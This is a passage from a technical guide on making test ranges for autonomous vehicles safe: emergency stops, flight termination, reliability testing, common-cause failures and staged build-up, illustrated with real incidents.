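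In practice, lost heartbeats tend to come in groups. If a building blocks the signal for 2 seconds, the vehicle misses 20 heartbeats in a row, and either timer would stop it. The team can move the antenna, keep the vehicle away from the blind spot, or lengthen the timer and enlarge the buffer to cover the extra distance the vehicle would travel.

Heartbeats also need a sequence number or time stamp, because some radios store messages when the link is poor and deliver them later. Without one, the vehicle could accept old heartbeats as new and keep moving after the transmitter has stopped sending them.

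The SafeStop system has a user-adjustable timer of this kind. According to AutonomouStuff, the transmitter's battery lasts up to 12 hours. If it runs out during a long test, the heartbeats end and the vehicle stops, which is inconvenient but safe on land.

A heartbeat shows only that the transmitter is working. The transmitter keeps sending it even while the operator is looking at a phone. A button that the operator must hold down provides slightly more evidence that they are paying attention, since the vehicle stops if they drop the transmitter.

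#### Who has priority

Several controllers can send commands to the same vehicle, including the autonomy software, a monitor, a remote station and a hand controller on a cable. The simplest safe rule is that any of them may stop the vehicle but only one at a time may drive it. A drive command from one controller must never cancel a stop command from another.

The U.S. Army has testers check this with the vehicle's wheels or tracks off the ground. While the vehicle is under cable control, they switch on the remote station and try to take over. If the attempt succeeds, someone could drive the vehicle remotely while a mechanic is working beside it.

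#### A deliberate reset

A stop should stay in force after its cause is gone. Otherwise, a vehicle that stopped because it lost its link could drive off when the link returns, even if a technician has walked up to it. A person should check the area before resetting the stop. The reset should not move the vehicle, which should start only on a separate command.

### A documented stop for ground robots

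DARPA, the US defence research agency, required three kinds of emergency stop for its Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots explored tunnels and caves. Each team built its own wireless stop and put stop buttons on its robots. The third kind was a wireless stop that the organisers controlled. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes its design in detail.

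Every mobile robot heavier than half a kilogram had to carry the organisers' receiver, a 9-gram radio working at around 900 megahertz. When the receiver picked up a stop signal, it switched one of its output pins from low to high voltage. The robot had to monitor this pin and stop safely within 30 seconds.

The pin stayed high until someone restarted the receiver or sent it a reset command. The robot had to obey its other two stops even when the pin's voltage was low. Each team's radios had their own encryption key, so a signal meant for one team's robots could not stop another's.

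The organisers used this stop to halt the robots after a run, so that staff could go in and collect them. Thirty seconds is reasonable for that, but far too long for a runaway robot. A robot moving at 2 metres per second could travel 60 metres before it had to be still.

The receiver also responded only to a stop signal, not to a loss of contact. That probably suited the competition, because radio travels badly underground and robots often had to explore out of contact. On a test range, the same design would let a vehicle keep going after it lost the link.

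The receiver used low voltage to mean "run" and started up in that state. The guide lists a brief power cut as a way to reset it, so a loose connector could cancel a stop while staff were approaching the robot. Teams could also read the pin with the robot's own computer, which could miss the stop signal if it had crashed. A range that copied this inexpensive design should add a heartbeat, make high voltage mean "run", and connect the output directly to the circuit that powers the motors.

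### Flight termination under standard 319

Flight termination means deliberately ending a flight so that the aircraft comes down inside the hazard area. Standard 319 applies when a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system. Range safety staff, and not the developers, control the system during the test. The main requirements are:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reliability | At least 0.999, with 95 percent confidence |
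| Single failures | None may disable the system or set it off in a way that creates an unacceptable safety risk |
| Independence | A failure elsewhere in the vehicle must not disable termination |
| Radio signal | At least 12 decibels above what the receiver needs, over 95 percent of directions around the vehicle |
| Order of commands | The receiver must accept an "arm" command before it accepts "terminate" |
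| Result | Debris must not endanger any protected area, even in the worst wind |
| Finality | Nobody can reverse a termination once it has started |

Twelve decibels is about 16 times the power, which allows for a weaker signal when the aircraft banks or rolls. The delay from command to termination must be consistent, and the Range Commanders Council notes that most ranges accept up to 250 milliseconds. In that time, a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 7.5 metres.

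An aircraft with an autopilot can keep flying steadily after it loses its radio link, so the standard treats it differently from one that would fall. Autonomously piloted vehicles must have at least two ways to end the flight, one of which must be a radio link used only for termination. If that link fails, the vehicle must enter a state that keeps it inside the hazard area. This rule is one of the standard's detailed solutions, so a range may approve a different solution that meets the same safety requirement.

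For remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the ordinary control link can serve as the second way to terminate the flight. The independent termination system then takes priority, and the ordinary link must not be able to override it or make it fail.

#### Ending the flight when the safeguard fails

Standard 319 allows a fail-safe, which ends the flight if the termination system is about to become useless. One version responds to falling battery voltage and must act while the termination equipment still has enough power to work. Another responds when the command signal has been missing for too long. Its time limit depends on the vehicle, since a faster vehicle can leave the area sooner.

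A fail-safe can destroy a healthy aircraft because of a brief radio fault. To make this less likely, engineers can connect two receivers so that neither one's fail-safe acts while the other still has a good signal. If each receiver wrongly detects a lost signal on one flight in 100 and the faults are unrelated, both do so on one flight in 10,000. If either receiver could act alone, a false detection would trigger a fail-safe on about one flight in 50. The connection must not block a direct termination command, so that a faulty receiver cannot prevent staff from ending the flight.

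The Range Commanders Council allows some unnecessary flight terminations, provided the developers accept that they may lose the aircraft and show that people and property remain protected.

#### Termination without a radio command

An aircraft may also carry a computer that automatically ends the flight, for example when the aircraft leaves its permitted path. The computer can replace a radio command only with specific approval for the mission, the vehicle and the range. It needs at least two independent tracking sources, and no gap in the tracking data may last longer than 3 seconds.

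An aircraft flying near a boundary at 250 metres per second would travel 750 metres during the three-second gap, so the cleared area has to allow for that distance. The standard also suggests an independent circuit that ends the flight if the computer malfunctions.

### How stopping goes wrong

#### A command nobody meant to send

On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, was flying normally from Edwards Air Force Base in California when it received commands to arm and destroy itself. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) attributes the commands to a range not involved in the flight. The aircraft shut down its engine and set its flaps for a "death spiral", according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. Another team, more than 100 miles (160 kilometres) away, was trying out the termination command before a different Global Hawk test.

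FlightGlobal reported that the signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The ranges coordinated their frequencies only within their own training areas. Investigators said the aircraft's altitude made overlapping signals more likely. Over smooth ground, a drone at 120 metres can receive signals from about 45 kilometres away, while an aircraft at 18 kilometres can receive them from about 550 kilometres away.

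Requiring an arm command first did not save the Global Hawk, because the other team sent both commands. A two-step sequence does protect against a slip by one operator. A wire from an operator's headset later pressed the space bar and started a Fire Scout helicopter's self-destruct procedure, according to Fox News' *Single Keystroke Nearly Self Destructs Unmanned Navy Copter*, citing a Pentagon report. The helicopter survived because the procedure needed further steps. To protect against another team's transmitter, each vehicle needs its own code, like the encryption keys in the tunnel competition.

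#### An engine that should have been off

An unwanted command to start is just as dangerous. In the US Navy accident of 23 June 2025, an uncrewed boat capsized a support boat while being towed out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. According to a Navy spokesperson quoted by DefenseScoop, a preliminary investigation indicated that an inadvertent command started the engine and the uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat. The Navy did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

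A propulsion lockout would probably have prevented the accident in either case. A lockout is a physical break in the system, such as an open battery switch or a closed fuel valve, that no radio or software command can undo. An idle command to the autonomy software would not have been enough, because another command could have cancelled it.

The crew could hardly have reacted in time. A boat accelerating at 3 metres per second squared covers a 10-metre towline in 2.6 seconds, about the time assumed earlier for a human to take over. The U.S. Army requires safe distances around ground vehicles to allow for uncommanded movement at full throttle, but a towing crew can't stay that far away.

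A locked-out boat cannot steer away from danger if its towline breaks, so the support crew should be able to remove the lockout, but only by a deliberate action. The same kind of lockout makes sense whenever people are close to a vehicle, such as during loading, repairs and recovery.

#### A stopped vehicle in another's path

A month later, another Navy test off California showed that a stationary boat can be a hazard. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, a second one hit its starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans reported the collision for Reuters, which had obtained videos of it. TRT World carried the same report and added that two sources had verified the videos.

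The cause is uncertain. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both Navy accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and third-party autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

Whatever the cause, the range should pause every nearby vehicle when one stops unexpectedly. A boat 100 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second would reach the stopped vehicle in 10 seconds, much sooner than anyone could fix a software fault. A shared stop control makes it easier to pause all the vehicles. Marshall and Everson, at the US Army's research laboratory, developed a wireless kill switch that lets one operator protect a test involving several drones.

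A stop shared by a group of vehicles must still suit each one. Cutting all the engines would be reasonable for boats in open water, but drones might first have to hold at different heights, with flight termination as a backup.

#### Moving again after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall report to the regulator NHTSA, Cruise said that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it commanded the car to leave the traffic lane. The company recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the cars would stay still after such a collision.

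A test vehicle that has hit something should stop and stay stopped until a person has checked underneath. Pulling over is a good response to a flat tyre in traffic, but after a collision the vehicle may be unable to detect who or what is under it. On a closed track, blocking the road causes little disruption.

In the MK30 crash of February 2025, the drone similarly came to rest on the ground and then climbed again. A latched stop at that point would have kept it down. But the false landings of December 2024 show that an automatic stop should require two independent signs that the drone is on the ground, such as an impact and a low reading from a separate altimeter.

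#### A lost-link response that did not happen

The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, was programmed to return to base if it lost its control link. On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with one about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland, and it instead flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the helicopter deviate from its programmed procedures, according to FlightGlobal (2010).

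A Navy captain said the Fire Scout travelled 23 miles (37 kilometres), in a statement quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles (64 kilometres) from the capital. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy then restricted how the aircraft could fly and developed a software fix.

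A return-to-base program is part of the vehicle's software, so it cannot protect people from every fault in that software. The range can check whether the vehicle is carrying out its response. If a helicopter that should be flying home is still heading away after, say, 30 seconds, the range should move to a stronger response that does not depend on the vehicle's software. A spare ground station is also worth having, since the Fire Scout could still receive commands from one.

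#### A termination that took too long

SpaceX's Starship rocket began to tumble during its first full test flight on 20 April 2023. According to the company, the automatic flight safety system issued a destruct command and all the explosives fired as expected, but the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds. SpaceX later strengthened and requalified the system, and the FAA included further analysis and testing of it in its list of corrective actions.

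A quick electrical response was therefore not enough. The buffer has to allow for the full time until the vehicle can no longer travel towards people. A drone that kept flying at 30 metres per second for 40 seconds after a termination command would cover 1,200 metres, compared with 7.5 metres in 250 milliseconds.

### Forcing a stop from outside

A range might prefer to stop a drone without adding anything to it. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (Azeem, Tareen and Ullah, 2026) tests this with a small four-propeller drone. When the drone crossed a geofence, a ground station was to jam the 2.4-gigahertz radio link between the drone and its controller. The paper reports a 95 percent success rate in breaking the link within 50 metres, based on 20 field trials.

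The single failure occurred with the jammer switched off, so that trial was a check that nothing happens without jamming. The other 19 attempts all succeeded, which is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 15 percent. In most of the trials described individually, the drone was on the ground. In one, it was in the air 50 metres away, and it landed.

The total delay was about 1.03 seconds, of which one second came from waiting for the next GPS update. A drone flying at 50 metres per second, the highest speed in the researchers' simulations, would cross the jammer's 50-metre radius in that time. The researchers also propose slowing the drone before it reaches the boundary, but they tested this only in simulation.

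The enforcement is only partly independent of the drone, though Azeem and colleagues describe it as independent. A GPS unit on the drone sends its position to the ground station over Wi-Fi. That type of Wi-Fi uses the same 2.4-gigahertz band as the jammer, so jamming may also cut off the position reports.

The effect of jamming also depends on what the drone does when it loses its link. Some drones land, while others return home and may cross a road on the way. An autonomous drone may not need the link and may continue its flight. Jamming stops such a drone only if losing a heartbeat signal triggers an independent stop on board, and in that case the range could switch off the heartbeat transmitter instead of jamming. The law also strictly limits jamming. It may be useful against an outside drone that enters the range, but it is a poor substitute for a stop system on the test vehicle.

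### Choosing the default response

The default response is what the vehicle does when it receives no further instructions. The team can choose one for each kind of trouble before the test:

1. List the events that should trigger a response, such as a lost link, an unreliable position or a collision.
2. For each event, rule out every response that needs the equipment that has failed.
3. Rule out any response that could carry the vehicle or its debris to people, using the worst speed, wind or current.
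4. Choose the mildest response left.
5. Set a time limit for it, and a stronger response for when the limit expires. The last response must not depend on the autonomy.
6. Decide who may reset the vehicle, and what that person must check first.

The procedure might lead to these defaults:

| Event | Car on a closed track | Boat in closed water | Winged drone over cleared land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link, reliable position | Brake to a stop | Hold position until the crew arrives | Circle, then return and land |
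| Unreliable position | Brake to a stop | Stop the engine and drop anchor | Circle briefly, then terminate |
| Collision | Brake and stay put | Stop the engine | Land in the nearest clear spot, or terminate if it can't hold its course |
| Emergency stop command | Brake and cut motor power | Stop the engine | Terminate |

Braking suits a car in nearly every case, because it doesn't require knowing the car's position and the car is safe when stationary. On a public road, a stopped car could cause a collision, so pulling over may be a better response to losing the link. On a closed track, the team can keep other vehicles away.

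A boat should stop its engine after a collision because someone may be in the water near the propeller. It will then drift, and in the current of 1 metre per second assumed earlier, 600 metres of clear water downstream gives the recovery crew 10 minutes. If the crew needs 20 minutes, it should start closer, or the boat needs an anchor that drops without help from the autonomy system.

An aircraft needs the most careful choice of response, because every option except landing uses energy or ends in a crash. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second and a height of 120 metres loses track of its position. It can circle by holding a steady bank, but a wind of 8 metres per second carries the circle towards the boundary. If the edge of the circle starts 400 metres from the boundary, and the drone would travel about 190 metres horizontally as it fell after termination, the team can let it circle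 for at most 26 seconds. In a wind of 4 metres per second, it could circle for about 58 seconds, so testing on calmer days more than doubles the time it has to recover its position.

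## Testing the safeguards before relying on them

The earlier risk budget assumes that the vehicle tries to escape on every flight, so the expected number of casualties depends heavily on how often the safeguards fail. If they fail once in 100 times instead of once in 1,000, that number is ten times higher. The tests are designed to find the vehicle's errors, but a broken safeguard can go unnoticed until it is needed.

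The safeguards therefore need stronger evidence than the vehicle does. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing the usual levels for an aircraft whose main function uses AI, so that engineers develop the backup to level A, the strictest, and the main function only to level C.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose that a stop system works with probability *R* each time. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. To show 99.9 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, a team needs so many trials that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

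*0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2*

The team therefore needs 2,995 successes and no failures. Each further nine in the claim takes about ten times as many trials:

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A team that wants to allow for one failure needs about 4,740 trials and has to choose that plan before testing starts. If it keeps testing until the results look good, the confidence is lower than 95 percent. If engineers repair the system after a failure, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier successes came from a different design.

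A short series of successful tests is weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable. Guardrails passed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A. By the same formula, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 19 percent.

Even this figure assumes that one trial's result does not affect the next and that the chance of failure is the same each time. The Guardrails flights tested different limits, so fewer than 14 trials apply to any one limit. If four had tested the geofence, for example, its failure rate could still be as high as 53 percent.

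Repeating an easy trial does not help much either. Someone can press a stop button 2,995 times in a warm garage without learning whether it works in the rain at the far end of the track. Replaying one recorded flight through a deterministic monitor 2,995 times counts as only one trial because the same input always gives the same output. The trials should vary in speed, distance, weather and battery charge about as much as the real tests will.

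### When thousands of full trials are impossible

A team could run 2,995 emergency stops of a ground vehicle in about 250 hours, at five minutes each, but each real flight termination could destroy an aircraft. The Range Commanders Council therefore accepts other evidence for the 0.999 reliability that its flight termination standard requires. The system must follow the standard's design rules, its components must pass their own tests, and the complete system must pass checks before flight.

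Component tests are much quicker than full trials. A ground vehicle's stop system might consist of a transmitter, a receiver, a relay and a brake. A test rig that operates the relay once a second completes 29,956 cycles in a little over eight hours. If each of the four parts fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the whole system fails less than four times in 10,000.

However, confidence in the whole chain is lower than in each part. Four separate results at 95 percent confidence give only about 81 percent confidence that all four are right. Raising this to 95 percent takes about 44,000 cycles per part. Component tests also miss faults between the parts, such as a plug in the wrong socket.

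Analysis can find some of those faults. Under the Range Commanders Council's standard, engineers must look for any single failure that could disable termination, including failures in other systems on the vehicle, and list the functions that cannot be tested. They must also show that one bent connector pin cannot trigger or prevent termination. The calculated reliability must cover at least 150 percent of the planned flight time. This calculation depends on accurate failure data, and it can miss design mistakes.

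Software needs a different approach, because it doesn't wear out and its faults may appear only with unusual inputs. For safety-critical software, the standard suggests limiting each subprogram to 200 executable lines and testing every path through it. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row can create 1,024 paths and 20 can create more than a million, so keeping a monitor small makes this testing more practical.

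A formal proof of the software, like the one Lowman and Van Besien proposed for the TACE Watchdog, can cover every input its mathematical model allows, but it can't rule out hardware faults such as a corroded connector.

The Department of Defense recommends combining such different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. "The vehicle always stops inside the cleared area" might depend on claims about the radio's range, the relay, the brakes and the size of the buffer. The team also records and answers possible objections, known as defeaters, such as "the relay tests took place only at room temperature". The department acknowledges that the overall confidence is hard to calculate. An assurance case can still expose a claim that nobody has tested.

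### Safeguards that fail together

A range usually has several safeguards. As with the two GPS receivers considered earlier, the safeguards' failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are unrelated. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on dependent failures, warns that ignoring dependence between failures means grossly underestimating risk. The slides give a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant as an example of a common cause.

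A simple model gives the size of the error. Let *p* be the failure rate of each safeguard and β the share of its failures that come from a cause disabling both. The chance that both fail is then:

*βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

The formula adds the probability that both safeguards fail from a shared cause to the probability that separate failures happen to coincide. If *p* is 0.01 and β is 0.1, both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about once in 925 tries. That is about 11 times the rate for independent safeguards, which is one in 10,000, and slightly higher than the one in 1,000 that the risk budget assumed.

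| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 10,000 tries |
| 1% | Once in about 5,050 |
| 10% | Once in about 925 |
| 50% | Once in about 200 |

Adding a third safeguard barely helps if the causes that disable the first two also disable it. If each safeguard fails once in 100 tries, three independent safeguards would all fail together once in a million tries. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from causes that disable all three, they fail together about once in 1,000 tries. The team would do better to remove the shared causes.

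Nobody knows β precisely for a new system. Engineers in other industries often estimate it by scoring a checklist about design and operation. This gives only a rough estimate, so a test range should check whether the test would still be acceptable if β were higher. Testing the safeguards one at a time gives no estimate of β, even if each passes hundreds of trials.

A common-cause failure requires both a fault and a connection between the safeguards. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) calls this connection a coupling mechanism. If two geofences use a software library that converts coordinates wrongly, the error is the cause and their shared use of the library is the coupling. A second computer running the same code would repeat the error.

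On a test range, the team should look for at least these shared causes:

| Shared cause | What it can disable together | A way to separate the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | The geofence, the return to base and the range's map | Track the vehicle with ground radar or cameras |
| Power | The monitor, the radio and electric brakes | Use separate batteries, and brakes that close without power |
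| Radio band | The stop command, the video and the remote controls | Use another band, and a heartbeat that stops the vehicle when it disappears |
| Software library | The geofences on the vehicle and on the ground | Write one independently, or add a stop that needs no software |
| One tired crew | The lookout, the override and the pre-run checks | Give the checks to someone outside the crew |

A single impact or fire can also destroy two devices that sit side by side. The Range Commanders Council suggests mounting duplicate components apart and, where possible, in different orientations, with separate cables and connectors.

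The team can test some of these links directly, for instance by switching off satellite navigation and seeing which safeguards stop working. If the geofence and the supposedly independent tracking display both freeze, they both depend on satellite navigation, a link the diagrams may not have shown.

### Keeping other software out of the safeguards

If any update to a vehicle's software could affect a safeguard, frequent updates would soon make the evidence that the safeguard works out of date. Code isolation, described in Section 5.2.6 of the Department of Defense's guidebook, separates safety-critical software from the rest. Developers build the two on separate platforms so that a fault in a route planner, for example, cannot spread to the flight controls.

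The separation also determines how much to retest. A change to critical software needs comprehensive tests, while a change elsewhere needs only limited ones. A team that updates its route planner every week can still rely on its 2,995 successful stops, as long as the planner cannot affect the stop system. The separation takes more work at the start and requires a modular design.

The monitor's isolation from the planner needs testing, because two programs on one computer may still compete for memory or processing time. Testers can crash the planner, fill its memory and flood the shared network with meaningless messages, while checking that the monitor still responds on time. Running the monitor on its own computer, as APL did with the TACE Watchdog, makes these tests easier to pass.

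Developers may also misjudge which software is critical. In the MK30 crashes of December 2024, the drones' altitude readings determined whether their propellers kept turning, yet an update to altitude software may look like a routine navigation improvement. A sensible rule is to treat software as critical if its output can feed into a safeguard or cut propulsion, whatever its main purpose.

### Causing failures on purpose

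In failure path testing, described in Section 5.4.6 of the guidebook, testers deliberately start a sequence of events that could lead to an error to see how the system handles it. Most tests, by contrast, show what a system does when everything works. The Department of Defense lists invalid inputs, lost network connections, crashes and full memory among the conditions to try. One technique is fuzz testing, which sends a program large numbers of malformed or random inputs.

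For a range's safeguards, the tests might include:

| What the team does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Stops the autonomy program while the vehicle is moving | The monitor takes over, and the stop button still works |
| Switches off the stop transmitter | The vehicle brakes when the heartbeat timer runs out |
| Repeats an old position message | The monitor treats the position as lost |
| Adds 80 metres to one position source | The range receives a disagreement alarm |
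| Slowly lowers the stop receiver's supply voltage | The vehicle stops before the receiver becomes unreliable |
| Commands the vehicle to cross a boundary | The monitor turns it back or stops it |

Testers can easily overlook a slow drop in voltage. The Range Commanders Council requires analysts to consider values outside the normal range as well as complete failures, because low voltage can leave a processor in an unknown state. Its list of hardware faults that can mislead software also includes a single wrong bit and a clock that runs too fast.

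The team should write down the expected result and time limit before each test. Otherwise, it may accept a slow stop because the vehicle eventually stopped. It should also check that the safeguard does nothing when no limit is broken. For automatic flight termination, the council requires tests both with and without violations, since a computer that ended every flight would pass if it were tested only for missed violations.

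These tests are dangerous if the safeguard doesn't work. The team can begin by testing it on a bench or with the vehicle's wheels off the ground. For a moving test, the team can set the monitor's boundary well inside the real one and keep the other safeguards on. If the monitor doesn't stop the vehicle, staff can still stop it before it reaches the real boundary.

Mistakes in the limits themselves need a separate check. If someone enters a corner of the geofence with two digits reversed, the monitor will enforce the wrong boundary. For automatic termination systems, the council suggests having two independent organisations validate the mission's data and requiring both to approve it. A smaller team could have a second person enter the surveyed corners separately and compare the two files.

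Automating the tests makes it practical to repeat all of them after every code change, as the department recommends. But no set of tests covers every failure path, and testers can inject only the failures they think of. The team should therefore add a test whenever something unexpected happens in a real run.

### From the button to the brake

A safeguard that worked last month may have a loose connector today. Before each run, the team should check the entire path from the button to the brake. A green light on the transmitter shows only that the transmitter has power. For a ground vehicle, the check could go like this:

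1. Compare the software versions and the limits on the vehicle with the approved list.
2. Raise the wheels, run the motor slowly and press each stop button in turn. Measure the time until the motor loses power and the brakes close.
3. Switch off the transmitter and time the stop again.
4. Switch it back on, and confirm that the vehicle stays still until someone resets it.
5. Lower the vehicle and stop it from walking pace at the point with the weakest radio signal.

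The person who will hold the stop control during the run should press it in the check, from the same place.

Duplicate parts need individual checks because a working part can hide the failure of its duplicate. If one of the two relays in a stop circuit has welded shut, a test of the whole circuit still passes, although the system has lost its spare. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of welding a particular relay, the chance that it has failed rises to about 1 percent after 100 runs without a separate test.

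Aircraft need a similar check, without destroying anything. The Range Commanders Council suggests a complete test in the three days before flight, using the flight batteries and the range's own transmitters. A simulator replaces any explosive and shows whether it received enough energy. A radio test follows in the hour before launch, and the crew has to repeat it if the receiver loses power afterwards.

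Any change to the system after a test can invalidate the result. The same standard requires the complete test to be repeated if someone unplugs a connector or if lightning may have damaged the system. Reconnecting a cable after a test also counts as a change, so the team must verify the new connection. On a ground range, the team should also recheck the system after fitting a heavier payload, changing the tyres or moving an antenna, since each can change the stopping distance or the radio range.

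A test result can be a warning even if it is within the limit. A brake that has closed in 0.1 seconds for months and now takes 0.3 may still meet a limit of 0.5 seconds, but something has changed. The council counts such an unusual result in a termination system as a failure. After any failure in flight, the approval for later flights lapses until range safety staff have accepted a written analysis and a correction. This rule is strict because staff no longer know how reliable a safeguard is after an unexplained fault.

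### Switching a safeguard off

A safeguard sometimes prevents a test, as the collision avoidance system did in Baltimore. If the team can't change the test to work with the safeguard on, it needs a procedure for switching the safeguard off, because the people who most want the run to go ahead are poorly placed to judge the risk.

The Range Commanders Council's rules on waivers are a useful model for temporarily switching off a safeguard, although they apply to termination equipment that does not meet a requirement. The applicant must explain why the exception is necessary, how it affects safety, what will reduce the added risk and how the system will meet the requirement by the time the waiver ends. Every range safety office involved must approve the waiver. A time-limited waiver covers a set period or number of flights.

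A range could adapt this as follows:

1. The test team explains in writing why the run cannot take place with the safeguard on.
2. An analyst recalculates the risk without it.
3. The team names a replacement that protects the same people from the same danger, and tests it while the original safeguard is still on.
4. The range safety officer approves the switch-off for named runs, with a place, a crew and an expiry time. If the risk is above the limit, only the range commander may accept it.
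5. Range safety staff switch the safeguard off, and every display shows that it is off.
6. They switch it on again after the last named run, or earlier if the site, the crew or the plan changes.

If one of the two safeguards that fail together once in 925 tries is off, the other fails once in 100, so the risk is about nine times as high. For the drone in the risk budget, expected casualties rise from about one to about ten per million flights. Flying at a site with a tenth as many people would bring them back to about one.

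A replacement safeguard should work at least as quickly as the original. A lookout can replace a slow boat's collision avoidance if the water is closed and the lookout has no other duty. For a fast aircraft, a person is a poor substitute for an automatic geofence, and a larger cleared area or a lower speed would be better.

Forgetting to switch the safeguard back on is dangerous. A timer or a restart can do it automatically, but only if this cannot cause a sudden manoeuvre. The Have Leash analysis showed that switching a monitor back on is also dangerous when the vehicle is already outside its limits. A ground vehicle should therefore be stationary and inside its limits when the safeguard comes back on, and it should pass the full pre-run check before it moves again.

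## Widening the tests step by step

Once the safeguards have passed their own tests, the autonomy can start to control the vehicle, first where a mistake would do the least harm and then with a little more freedom at each stage. The Department of Defense advises teams to start small because nobody can test every combination of vehicle behaviour and surroundings. Teams therefore also have to use each stage to identify which cases deserve the slower, more expensive tests that follow.

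### The build-up sequence

| Stage | What is new | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software's decisions | It stays within its limits in a large set of cases, including some chosen to make it fail |
| Bench | The vehicle's own computers, connected to a simulated world | Commands arrive on time and every safeguard responds |
| Restrained vehicle | Real motors, vibration and sensor noise | The measured movements match the simulation |
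| Slow runs, or high ones for an aircraft | Free movement | The vehicle stops or recovers within the predicted distance |
| Normal runs, with one new hazard at a time | Traffic, obstacles and bad weather | The vehicle copes with each hazard alone and together with the earlier ones |

Simulation can cover an enormous number of cases, but only by simplifying them, so the department recommends alternating between large batches of simplified tests and a few accurate ones that check the results. The team learns little from cases the software is already known to fail or to pass easily. If a simulated car always stops for a pedestrian 60 metres away and never for one at 15 metres, most of the track runs should put the dummy between those distances. The plan should still include a few easy cases, because Li and colleagues found autopilots that failed easier cases after passing harder ones.

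Aircraft can't fly very slowly, so test teams use height to allow time for recovery. An aircraft that loses control and descends at 50 metres per second has 60 seconds to recover if it starts at 3,000 metres, but only 6 if it starts at 300. Aircraft don't have that height during take-off and landing, so a team can leave those stages to a person or a proven autopilot. Under Hobbs and colleagues' plan for Have Leash, a human pilot would fly the aircraft into the range before the test began and out of it afterwards.

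Testers can also run the same autonomy software on different vehicles at different stages. The Department of Defense suggests moving from a simulated aircraft to a small, cheap drone such as the TigerShark, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft the software is meant for.

Adding one hazard at a time makes failures easier to explain. Buse and Kraus (2022), in *Embracing "Fly Fix Fly"*, describe a Boeing test that changed many things at once. Dominator, a drone weighing about 80 pounds (36 kilograms), had crashed on its eighth flight attempt. For the ninth, the team took it to a new range and loaded it about 8 percent heavier than ever before. Its electrical equipment drew more power than on earlier flights, the wind was gusty and close to the limit, and several team members were new. The drone climbed no higher than about 80 feet (24 metres), turned downwind,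 sank and hit the ground. The investigators listed ten contributing factors and could not single out one as the cause.

Testers should keep earlier hazards in the test when they add a new one, because a vehicle that handles each hazard alone may fail when they occur together. The MK30 that crashed in February 2025 might well have passed one test with a drone overhead and another with a cart below.

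### Conditions for starting a run

A test card lists the steps of a run, and it should also list the conditions for starting, each worded so that the answer is yes or no. Hobbs and colleagues planned to fly only in clear weather and between a fixed minimum and maximum altitude, with every scenario tried in simulation beforehand and a safety pilot ready to take control throughout. For an uncrewed vehicle, the list might be:

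- The cleared area is empty, and someone is watching its edges.
- Every safeguard has passed its pre-run check.
- The same software version has passed this case at the previous stage.
- The card states what the vehicle should do, and how far it may depart from that.
- The weather is within limits along the whole route.
- Each person has one main task and has rehearsed it.

The wording of a test condition matters, as the crash of a Boeing drone called Phantom Ice shows. The team measured the wind at the runway, where it was within limits, although trees on the nearby hills were moving. At 100 feet (30 metres) the wind was much stronger, and the small drone pitched up and down and then dived into the ground. A condition that limited the wind at the planned flying height would probably have stopped the launch.

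Another hazard analysis just before the first flight can be worth the delay. The Department of Defense reports that experts applied STPA to a drone flown by a neural network after it had gone through the mandatory safety reviews. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The procedures were sometimes unclear about how control would pass between the human and the autonomy, and the manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe may have been unsafe.

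### Abort calls and the rule for going back

Anyone taking part should be able to end a run with an agreed word, and should not have to give a reason until the vehicle is safe. In the US Air Force, any crew member can call "knock it off" to end the manoeuvre for everyone. A mistaken call usually means repeating one run, so nobody should be criticised for making one.

The call has to trigger a response that the team prepared for that point in the run. Dominator's eighth flight attempt shows what can happen without one. The drone sat on a launch truck with its engine running, and the engine began to overheat because no air was flowing past it. The card did not cover this. Shutting down the engine and starting again would have been safer, but farm workers near the planned route had already delayed the flight, and the time slot was running out. The test conductor, who was new to the job, sent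 the truck down the runway early to cool the engine. A double click had probably switched the launch command on and immediately off again, so the drone left the truck without the right settings for a climb, struck the side of the truck and slid down the runway upside down.

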